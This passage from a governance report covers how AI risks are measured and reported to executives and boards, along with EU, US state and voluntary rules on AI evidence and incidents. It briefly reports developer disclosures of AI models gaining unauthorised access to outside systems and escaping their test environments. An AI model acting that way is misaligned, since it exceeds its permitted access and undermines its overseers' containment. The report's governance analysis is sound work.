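The kind of harm an indicator measures also matters. *Thinking about process safety* (Hopkins, 2009) separates the choice between leading and lagging indicators from the choice between personal safety, which concerns injuries such as falls, and process safety, which concerns events such as explosions. A company can have excellent personal safety figures and still be close to a process safety disaster. Whewell recalls an oil company's managing director who, after an accident that killed two people, presented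 figures showing that injuries had fallen year after year. The director admitted that the figures had given no sign of the poor control behind the accident. For an AI agent, customer satisfaction and average accuracy could mislead in the same way, because neither measures how much money one determined fraudster can extract.

Leading indicators also have limits. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, says they give managers a chance to act on developments but cautions that they don't predict the future. For example, a weekly test of split refunds wouldn't detect a new kind of trick.

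### Thresholds fixed in advance

A threshold needs a number, an action and a person with the authority to take it. People should agree on all three before they see the result, because afterwards those who want to keep the system running can usually find a reason to treat the quarter as an exception. HSE adds that management, not the person responsible for the activity, should set the acceptable limit. At the retailer, for example, the head of the refund team shouldn't decide how many wrong refunds are too many.

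Without a threshold, a reader can't tell whether a score requires action. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that scored each risk out of 64, before and after its safeguards, but set no maximum for the second score. The same developer promised "rigorous security protocols" for its most capable models without defining "rigorous".

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes pairing a threshold for an indicator of risk with a threshold for an indicator of how well the controls work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, or the developer pauses. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60 per cent on a test of hacking skills requires a particular level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent. For the retailer, the rule might be that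 if the agent handles more than 300,000 conversations a quarter, the payment system must block all 1,000 split refunds in a test. That rule would have stopped the expansion to 500,000 until the repair was finished. The paper acknowledges that nobody can yet link capabilities to risks this precisely for advanced AI. Doing so is easier for a refund agent, because the retailer knows roughly what a wrong refund costs.

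The retailer also has to choose how many false alarms it will tolerate. Suppose two incidents per 100,000 conversations is normal, which means ten in a quarter with 500,000 conversations. If incidents occur independently, a threshold of 15 would set off a false alarm in about 8 per cent of quarters, or once every three years. If the true rate doubled, the count would still stay below 15 about 10 per cent of the time. Both error rates are reasonable. But when the agent handled only 200,000 conversations, the normal count was four, and a threshold of eight would have missed a doubling about 45 per cent of the time. A small deployment produces too few incidents for this kind of alarm to work well, so its managers should rely more on tests of the controls.

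### Delay and immediate triggers

A quarterly report covers about 90 days, and collecting, checking and approving the figures might take another 30. An event on the first day of the quarter then waits 120 days before executives read about it. If events are spread evenly over the quarter, the average one waits 45 days for the quarter to end and 30 more for the report, which makes 75. For a period of T days and a preparation time of p days:

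average delay = T/2 + p, longest delay = T + p

This assumes that someone notices the event on the day it happens, so the real delay could be longer. If the agent made unauthorised refunds in 0.1 per cent of conversations, it would make about 420 during an average delay and 670 during the longest.

More frequent reports help, but only up to a point. A monthly report with ten days of preparation has an average delay of 25 days and a maximum of 40. A weekly report that takes a day to prepare still has an average delay of four and a half days, much longer than the one night the September fraud took. Frequent reports also take up staff time, and executives may stop reading them.

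The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's reporting principles base the frequency of reports on how fast the risk can change, and require more frequent reports in a crisis, with some figures available within the day. The AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, lets organisations decide how often to review their risks. Quarterly reports are reasonable for trends, budgets and overdue repairs. For anything that can do serious damage in less than a quarter, the retailer needs triggers that work outside the schedule. Under the Basel governance guidelines, banks should bring urgent information promptly to senior management and, where appropriate, the board. Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2026), expects boards to oversee AI strategies with clearly defined triggers for action when a system does not operate as expected.

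For the refund agent, the triggers might look like this.

| Trigger | Immediate action | Who hears, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Payments on one complaint pass £1,000 | Software switches refunds off | Duty manager at once, chief operating officer within an hour |
| The agent gives one customer's personal details to another | Duty manager takes the agent offline | Data protection lead and chief operating officer the same day |
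| A split refund gets through the weekly test | Engineers switch refunds off until a retest succeeds | Head of customer service the same day |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Every refund goes to a human until the fixed tests pass | Risk function the same day |

The £1,000 trigger would have stopped the September fraud at the seventh payment, with a loss of £1,050 instead of £60,000. It would not have caught the original four payments of £150, which came to only £600, so the retailer still needs the monthly comparison with the bank's list.

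Whoever is on duty must be able to switch refunds off without asking permission, since the person who could give it may be asleep. HSE recommends that one person collect the indicators and raise the alarm if any leaves its permitted range. This makes responsibility clear, but that person needs a deputy. The retailer should also practise, for example by having engineers send a series of payments to a dummy account every few months to check that the software cuts them off and that the right people's phones ring.

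Automatic triggers cover only the failures someone thought of. Employees therefore need a way to escalate something odd that hasn't crossed any threshold, without first having to prove that it is serious.

### Nine incidents instead of four

Executives can read the report's main indicator as either worsening or improving. Incidents have more than doubled, from four to nine, but conversations have grown faster, from 200,000 to 500,000, so the rate has fallen from 2.0 to 1.8 incidents per 100,000 conversations. A presenter could alarm the board by quoting only the counts or reassure it by quoting only the rates.

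Neither comparison is strong evidence of change. Suppose traffic had been equal in the two quarters and the agent no more dangerous in one than in the other. Each of the 13 incidents would then have been equally likely to fall in either quarter. The chance of nine or more in the second is:

(715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 8,192 ≈ 0.13

The numerator counts the ways to place 9 or more of the 13 incidents in the second quarter, and the denominator, 2 to the 13th power, counts all the ways to place them. Chance alone would therefore put at least 9 incidents in the second quarter about 13 per cent of the time, even without the extra traffic. With the extra traffic, an unchanged agent would be expected to have 9.3 of the 13 incidents in the second quarter, almost exactly the 9 that occurred.

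The fall in the rate is just as uncertain. With so few incidents, the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere between a quarter and four times the old rate, so "no clear change" would be an honest summary. The report should also mention any change in how staff look for incidents, because a better search can raise the count even if the agent hasn't changed.

The average is also the wrong basis for deciding about refunds. The September fraud was one of nine incidents and happened in one of 500,000 conversations, so it barely changes either the incident rate or the share of conversations with an unauthorised refund. The quarter's total loss of £62,400 is well under the £150,000 that the head of customer service was asked to accept in the evidence pack. An executive who saw only these three figures might well switch refunds back on.

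But the single fraud caused 96 per cent of the loss, and only the time of night limited it. It also revealed a method that the same customer, or anyone who hears about it, could use again. The £150,000 was an estimate for many small errors, and the pack had stated that it didn't cover customers who try to trick the agent. Past averages are a poor guide to how often people will use a trick that has just worked. The retailer should therefore turn refunds off after any severe incident, regardless of the rate, and keep them off until someone has explained the cause and a test shows that the repair works. It has to define "severe" beforehand. The definition might include any loss above £5,000, any disclosure of personal data, and any method that a stranger could easily repeat.

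### Targets and colours

Indicators tend to lose their value when people's bonuses or reputations depend on them. The refund team could lower its incident rate by narrowing the definition of an incident, or by counting abandoned chats as conversations. Adding 100,000 abandoned chats would lower the rate for nine incidents from 1.8 to 1.5 per 100,000 conversations without making anyone safer.

The retailer can make its indicators harder to manipulate by taking counts from the bank's list where possible, keeping a dated version of each definition, and recalculating the previous quarter whenever a definition changes. Any indicator can still be manipulated, so internal audit should sometimes check things that nobody reports on. HSE suggests reviewing the full set of indicators every few years. That is too slow for an AI system whose underlying model may change several times a year, so a review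 after each major change would be more sensible.

Colour ratings are popular because busy people can read them quickly. Both HSE and Whewell recommend traffic-light ratings, but Whewell also warns that "greens are not always good". He had seen data reported in a form that met senior managers' expectation that all was well, and he advises caution about any performance that looks too perfect.

A colour also hides uncertainty. Suppose the retailer's limit is three incidents per 100,000 conversations. The measured rate of 1.8 would be rated green, but the upper end of its interval is 3.4, so the true rate could be above the limit. The retailer could use green only when the whole interval is below the limit, which would make this quarter amber. It could use grey for controls that nobody has tested, because a blank or green would suggest that they work. The number, the interval and the limit should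 appear beside the colour.

When a report combines many controls into one colour, averaging them hides a single failed control, while using the worst colour of any control soon makes the warning routine. With 20 independent controls, each with a 5 per cent chance of being red in a given quarter, the worst-colour rating would be red 64 per cent of the time. Listing the failed controls by name avoids both problems and takes only a few lines.

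### How bad news gets lost

A report with all the right headings can still mislead, because the people who supply the facts may have reasons to soften them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* argues that incentives to perform well and report good news, repeated at each level of management, can leave senior managers with only a small fraction of the information they need. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, an analyst writes "the agent can be tricked into unlimited payments", a team leader changes this to "some residual exposure to abuse", and a department head includes it under "minor issues in progress".

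Even mild filtering adds up when concerns pass through several people on the way to senior management. If four people in turn each drop one concern in five, only 41 per cent reach the top (0.8 to the fourth power). This assumes that people drop concerns at random, but in practice they probably drop the embarrassing ones first, and those may be the ones executives most need to hear.

One remedy is to let people report to the board without going through the management chain. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's guidelines recommend that internal audit reports reach a bank's board or its audit committee without interference from management, and that the chief risk officer be able to meet the board with no executives present. They also recommend that a bank publicly disclose the removal of its head of internal audit or chief risk officer, so that management can't quietly get rid of an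 inconvenient one. EqualAI suggests confidential sessions without management for discussing AI. Direct access to the board protects people who have found a problem, but they still need other means of finding it.

Internal audit could show directors some of the unfiltered evidence by attaching the original files of every severe incident and ten near misses chosen at random. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a split refund that a clerk spotted by chance. Suppose 12 of the quarter's 60 near misses share a cause that management's summary doesn't mention. A random ten would include at least one of the 12 about 91 per cent of the time. If only one of the 60 was important, the chance of drawing it would be 17 per cent, so a sample is better at revealing patterns than single events. The auditors also have to draw the sample from a list that the refund team can't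 edit, because otherwise the team could remove cases beforehand.

Recording dissent preserves disagreements that a summary would otherwise leave out. The US nuclear regulator allows employees and contractors to file a formal "differing professional opinion" against a management decision or an established staff view (NRC, 2015). Reviewers can also refuse to agree to a draft. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* explains that the document then carries the reviewer's name with a note of non-concurrence, and a form triggers a formal written response.

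These procedures take time. A revision (NRC, 2023) introduced a rapid process and updated the agency's goals for timeliness. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) reports that the agency changed the programme again in March 2026. An official described past handling of cases as "pretty slow" and thought many of the issues had little bearing on safety. Congress had also directed the agency to keep each disagreement's effect on decisions and schedules in proportion to its safety significance. A faster process is good for decisions, but the officials who judge significance may be the ones whose decision is in dispute.

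A retailer needs a much simpler process. Suppose the fraud analyst objected in July when the refund team asked to postpone the payment repair. The report could include two sentences in the analyst's own words, with management's answer below. The chief operating officer could still have allowed the delay, but would have known that a specialist had advised against it.

### Directors without technical knowledge

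Even an accurate report may go to people who can't judge it. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, cited by EqualAI, 66 per cent of respondents said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI. In late 2025, APRA examined a group of large Australian banks, insurers and pension trustees and found that many boards were still developing the technical knowledge to challenge management. These boards also relied too much on suppliers' presentations and summaries, without looking closely enough at risks such as unpredictable behaviour. This is direct evidence from a regulator, though it covers only large financial firms and APRA doesn't give the number of boards.

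Thresholds reduce how much directors need to know. A director doesn't have to understand language models to see that the retailer promised to switch refunds off above a certain rate and then didn't. But a badly chosen threshold could falsely reassure the board for years, so the best times to bring in an outside expert are when the retailer sets its thresholds and after a severe incident, rather than for an hour at every quarterly meeting. EqualAI also recommends training directors and considering board candidates who know about AI.

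The people who are supposed to help the board often lack expertise too. APRA reports that many internal audit and risk teams lack the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents and automated decisions. So an auditor with direct access to the board may have little to add to management's account. Before relying on the auditor, directors could ask what he or she has tested personally. At the retailer, an auditor who has tried to split a refund and watched the payment system block it can give a much better answer than one who has only read the refund team's report.

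## What laws, standards and pledges require

Rules about AI safety can require an organisation to keep evidence, report problems to its own leaders, or report them to someone outside. Legislators have written at length about evidence and outside reports, but much less about what executives and directors must be told. The clearest instructions on that come from voluntary texts. These documents don't show whether companies comply, and many of the rules have yet to take effect.

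Most of the rules also cover only certain companies or uses, and the retailer's refund agent falls outside nearly all of them. EU law does not class refunds as a high-risk use, the new American state laws concern the largest AI developers, and the retailer is not a bank. None of these AI laws requires an evidence pack on the refund agent, so the retailer would keep one to avoid losing money. Suppose, however, that the retailer also has shops in France and uses a bought-in system to rank job applicants there. Recruitment is on the EU's list of high-risk uses.

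The table lists the main duties. A provider is a company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

| Who | Duty | How often or how fast | For whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system, EU | Write technical documentation, keep logs | Before sale, with updates | Authorities | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
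| Deployer of a high-risk system, EU | Monitor the system, keep its logs, suspend it if it presents a risk | Continuously; logs for at least six months | Provider and authorities | Same |
| Provider of a high-risk system, EU | Report serious incidents | Within 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the widest harms | National authority or EU AI Office | National penalties, or AI Office fines on the same scale |
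| Developer of the most advanced general-purpose models, EU | Write a model report | Before release, after material changes, and every six months for the most capable model | EU AI Office | None for leaving the voluntary code; up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for breaking the Act |
| Large developer, California | Publish a safety framework, summarise risks from internal use, report incidents | Framework yearly; summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | The public; the state's emergency office | Up to $1 million per violation |
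| Large developer, New York (from 2027) | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | The public; the state | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Organisation certified to ISO/IEC 42001 | Hold a management review | At intervals it plans | Top management | Possible loss of the certificate |
| Large US bank | Inventory, validate and monitor conventional models | In proportion to risk | Its own management | None under the guidance itself |
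| Signatory of the White House accord | Run controls, check them internally, hire an outside auditor, give a board committee the results | No interval reported | Board committee | None |

Illinois will add a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028.

### Records under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the most detailed of these texts, and most of its duties apply to providers. The software firm that built the applicant-ranking system is its provider, and the retailer is its deployer.

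Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to write technical documentation before it sells the system and to keep it up to date. The documentation must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements and be clear enough for authorities to assess it (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the system's purpose and version, its design, its limitations, changes over its lifetime, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. An organisation that already kept a good evidence pack would have most of this. However, the annex has no separate entry for what nobody has tested, so a provider could follow its headings and still omit that information, which is the most useful warning.

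Two rules in Article 9 are close to good practice. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The software firm would therefore have to decide, before seeing any results, how much the system's ratings of men and women may differ. But the Act lets the firm choose the number, so a lenient threshold would also comply. Article 9 also requires someone to have judged the residual risk acceptable. It doesn't require the provider to name that person, though a name makes an acceptance of risk easy to check later.

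Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act lists what the log must contain, including the times of each use and who verified each match. For other systems, it gives only the purposes of logging, such as spotting risks and helping the deployer monitor the system. The software firm could easily produce a log that records every ranking but omits the version of the model that made it. An investigator would have the same difficulty as with the four refund payments that lacked a complaint number.

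Providers must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18). They must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Article 19). The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets the same minimum for logs under deployers' control, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If the retailer deletes its logs after six months and internal audit reviews the system once a year, about half the year's logs will be gone by the time of the review.

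The retailer must also monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If there is reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, the retailer must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. It can't do any of this well if the recruiters who notice odd rankings can't reach the person with authority to switch the system off.

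The Act comes closest to regulating reports to executives in Article 17, on quality management. Providers must have written procedures for testing, record-keeping and incident reporting, as well as "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 17*). They must therefore write down who is responsible for what, though an organisation chart could meet this requirement even if nobody used it. The article doesn't require reports to reach the board or set how often they should.

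Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after the sale, following a monitoring plan that forms part of the technical documentation. EU legislators intended to impose a single template for the plan, but dropped the template in 2026 to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

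Deployers often depend on a supplier's evidence, and a recent change to Article 25 helps some of them. If a company turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one, it becomes the provider, with all a provider's duties. The original firm must then supply enough documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But the original firm is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will probably include such a clause in their terms.

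For most high-risk uses, nobody outside the provider has to read the documentation before the system goes on sale. According to the 2026 amendments, biometric systems are currently the only listed use subject to outside assessment. The software firm would assess the applicant-ranking system itself, and an authority might not read the documentation until something had gone wrong.

### Serious incidents

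The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For the applicant-ranking system, the most likely of these is a breach of fundamental rights rules through unlawful discrimination. If the retailer discovers that the system marks down women who have taken parental leave, the retailer must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

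The provider must report to the national authority as soon as it has established that the system probably caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page shortens the limit to 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that harms people across several countries. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

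The quarterly report is too slow to trigger outside reports within these deadlines. It takes 30 days to prepare, so even an incident on the last day of the quarter would reach executives 15 days too late. The wording also suggests that the period can start when the deployer learns of the incident, so if the retailer is slow to tell the software firm, most of the period could be gone. The two companies need an agreed contact and a rule for urgent cases.

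After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. But it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If engineers want to see whether changing the instructions fixes the problem, a pack that preserves the exact model, instructions and settings makes it easier to test this on a copy and leave the original alone.

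### Which dates apply

Published guides give different start dates for incident reporting. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) page, which announced draft guidance on reporting, gives August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Commission's page predates the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the EU adopted on 8 July 2026. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to start. The legislators said they changed the law because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up authorities to supervise the rules.

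The new regulation postpones three sections of the Act, which cover the classification of high-risk systems, the duties on documentation, logs and quality management, and the duties of deployers. Monitoring after sale and incident reporting are in a different chapter and are not on the regulation's list of postponed provisions, so on a literal reading they have applied since 2 August 2026. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk in law don't start until the later dates, so Latvijas Banka's dates make more sense. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also supports those dates, since it gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the rules for the listed uses, with no exception for incident reports.

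Systems already on the market before the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The provider needs to have sold only one unit before that date. If the software firm lawfully sells its first copy of the applicant-ranking system on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. The exemption may not last long for a product whose underlying model changes several times a year, though providers will probably argue that a new model version is not a significant change of design.

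Nobody can yet judge from experience whether these parts of the Act improve evidence. The Commission's template for monitoring plans is due only three months before the first deadline, which leaves little time to build a system around it.

### Fines and inspections

Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches of the duties on providers and deployers. For a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. The Digital Omnibus extends this lower limit to somewhat larger companies.

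National authorities will supervise most systems. The EU's AI Office supervises systems built by the same company as the general-purpose model they run on, with some exceptions, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can order a company to keep all relevant data and documents, to give access to an AI system and explain it, and to admit inspectors, who can copy records and seal premises. A company that refuses may have to pay up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for every day of delay. For a company with a yearly turnover of €100 billion, that would be about €13.7 million a day.

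The office can also ask for information without compelling an answer. A company that chooses to reply can still be fined if the information is incorrect or misleading. This gives the people who assemble an evidence pack a reason to leave a gap in it rather than enter something false.

### Model reports and the EU code

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to, for example, public health, public security or fundamental rights. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample company policy that shows what a signatory to the Code would have to promise. METR, an organisation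 that evaluates AI models, based it mainly on the Code's safety chapter.

Before releasing a model, the developer writes a report on the model's risks and the measures against them, and gives it to the AI Office. It updates the report when something material changes. It also repeats the full risk assessment for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if the model and its uses haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. METR's draft adds lighter tests between full assessments, for example before the developer gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it.

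The six-month rule may seldom have much effect on the leading developers. At the pace of releases that Gomez and colleagues estimate, a developer will usually have to do a full assessment of its next model before six months have passed. The older model is then no longer the most capable, so its report is updated only if someone notices a material change. Customers may go on using the older model for years.

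The Code is unusually clear about who should do what inside the company. It assigns oversight of systemic risk to the management body in its supervisory role, usually a board committee, or to another independent body. Executives are responsible for managing the risks. A senior manager who is not in charge of research or products supports and monitors the work, and internal or external auditors give the overseers an independent view. This is close to the three lines model, but usefully adds that the person monitoring the risk should not also be responsible for launching the product. The Code gives less detail about what these people's reports should contain.

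The Code also addresses the difficulty of collecting evidence after an incident. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories set up processes under Commitment 9 to track and document relevant information, report serious incidents without undue delay and correct the causes. These processes cover a model's whole life, including the period before release. A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has a legal duty to report serious incidents, but must find its own way to show that it can do so.

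### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish, follow and annually review a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

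SB 53 also covers unreleased models. A developer may use a new model internally for months, perhaps to write code for the next one, and a dangerous fault could cause harm during that time. Developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. These summaries have the same weakness as an executive report, because an official who reads that the risk is low doesn't automatically receive the tests behind that conclusion.

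Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report an agent that broke into someone else's database without injuring anyone.

One part of SB 53 does regulate what directors are told. Large developers must give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must share those concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company need not share the concern with that person. Binding duties to bring unfiltered bad news to the board are rare in these texts, and this one works only if employees use the channel.

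New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers, reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. A developer that operates in both states would need to prepare for the shorter deadline, and its first reports will contain more guesses.

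Illinois's SB 315, signed by the governor in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028, so there are no results yet. Their value will depend heavily on the standard the auditors use. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, it can pass with an undemanding one.

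### Standards for management

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, deals more directly with executives. Clause 9.3 requires top management to review the organisation's AI management system at planned intervals. The review must consider what happened to earlier decisions, relevant changes inside and outside the organisation, and trends in faults and their correction, in measurements, and in audit results. It must end with decisions about improvements and changes, and the organisation must keep a record of the results. Because each review starts with the actions from the last one, a retailer that followed the clause would be unlikely to forget the overdue payment repair.

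But the organisation chooses the interval, and a yearly review would satisfy the wording. A certificate shows that an outside body found a working management system, but doesn't establish that any particular AI system is safe, so a board that receives the certificate in place of test results learns little about the refund agent.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and offers no certificate, though a customer could make its recommendations a condition of a contract. It makes executive leaders responsible for decisions about AI risk and recommends that organisations document the residual risks to buyers and users. Responsibility for decisions and residual risks are both sensible headings for an executive report.

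Banks have more experience with this kind of guidance, but theirs has become looser. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 text known as SR 11-7, is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It sensibly advises that banks should normally validate a model before first using it, and that a bank that can't wait should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and restrict its use. It also advises that internal audit should judge whether the checks are rigorous, without repeating them.

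Excluding generative and agentic AI leaves a gap where banks most need advice. The Federal Reserve expects each bank to use its existing risk management to choose suitable controls for these tools. The trade newspaper American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes this for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. The regulators could have applied to agents the principle that an independent expert should challenge a model before a bank relies on it, because that principle doesn't depend on the technology. There is a case for waiting to write anything more specific, because detailed rules written for last year's agents could soon be useless.

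### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page pledge with President Trump. Mascellino calls the pledge the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Duball calls the pledge the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

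Companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, promise four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intend, during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems or gaining access to them in unintended ways.
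2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Because of its last layer, this text is the most explicit of all about reporting to the board. The committee hears from both the auditors and management, so it can compare their accounts. Besides receiving reports, it must ensure that repairs happen. If a law had contained the same sentence, it would have filled the main gap in the EU rules.

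But the accord is a pledge, which Trump described as "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Neither journalist reports a deadline for setting up the committees, a required frequency of reports, a duty to publish findings, or a rule about who chooses and pays the external auditor. Suppose an auditor tells a company's committee that the barrier between the company's test environment and the internet fails in one trial out of 20. The committee has promised to see that the company repairs it. But if the committee gives way because the repair would delay a profitable launch, the accord gives nobody outside the company the right to learn of the finding or act on it.

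### Can companies check themselves?

The main argument for self-policing is that the people who build a model know its weaknesses best. Trump argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders have trouble getting into them. Developers can also change a control in an afternoon, while Congress may need years to change a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI were already obsolete because of technological progress. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the accord as a start. According to its text, its measures might one day become law.

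The companies can also cite their own disclosures. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached outside their test environments. These reports embarrassed the companies, so self-policing evidently produces some candour, but the reports don't show how many incidents went unreported.

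Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies technology and society, objects that the companies have the wrong incentives. Pascal wants strong legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers, which leads them to take risks that fall on the public. On this view, a board committee doesn't solve the problem, because its members answer to shareholders who gain if the company releases a model first.

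That companies know their own systems best is a good reason to let them run most of the tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone whether the results are good enough. Financial auditors know less about a business than its managers do, and investors still want an auditor's opinion. An outsider needs access to the evidence and enough skill to question it, and the accord's external auditors might have both. The disagreement is about what should happen when an auditor and a company reach different conclusions.

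The UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' voluntary cooperation. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises the institute's work but warns that cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company's assessment of safety differs from the public one. The committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims, of mandatory incident reports and evidence of safety before release, and of any power to halt a deployment. It also wants better protection for whistleblowers.

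These gaps depend on one another, because verification achieves little if nobody can stop a model that fails it, and a power to stop models is hard to use well without evidence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's proposals are recommendations, and the government decides whether to make them law. Britain would also have trouble applying such a law alone because, as the committee acknowledges, most of the firms that build the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China. The committee therefore also wants an international convention.

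*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as an attempt at a middle course in response to a dilemma. Acting early may fix bad rules in place, while acting late may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, so that public bodies can check their claims. Even if the first rules are poor, the reports they generate should help legislators write better ones.

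SB 53 is better suited to this more modest aim than to proving that a model is safe. The law's success depends on choices California is still making, such as how detailed the companies' frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. An office that receives hundreds of vague summaries would have the same problem as a director with a thick folder of green ratings. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs more organisations able to evaluate AI systems and must make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

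The report's contributors know the subject from several sides, which is useful, but their current jobs are worth knowing when reading it. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California emergency office that receives the companies' reports, and an adviser to the project now works at OpenAI. Few people understand frontier AI well enough to check it, and the companies, regulators and auditors are all trying to hire them.

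## Tests of automated evidence collection

A team that assembles an evidence pack by hand every quarter will often finish it after the system has changed again. Software can instead collect much of the evidence at each change and hold back a new version until the evidence is complete. Researchers published several designs for such software in 2025 and 2026, most with a working prototype, and tested them mainly on public datasets, old software projects and invented cases. These tests can show whether the software works as intended, but none measured whether it prevents accidents.

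### From a rule to a release decision

The designs follow much the same sequence. The table applies it to the next version of the retailer's refund agent, with invented details.

| Step | What happens | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule written as code | A person turns a requirement into a test with a pass mark | The payment system must block all 1,000 split refunds in a test |
| Probe | A small program runs the test or records facts about the system | The program sends 1,000 split refunds to a copy of the payment system, which blocks 997 |
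| Signed record | Software saves the result with the date, the versions and a signature | 997 of 1,000 blocked, agent 4.3, payment rules version 4 |
| Gate | Another program allows the release or holds it | Agent 4.3 stays on hold |
| Open item | Software opens a task for each failure | Head of payments to find out why three refunds got through |

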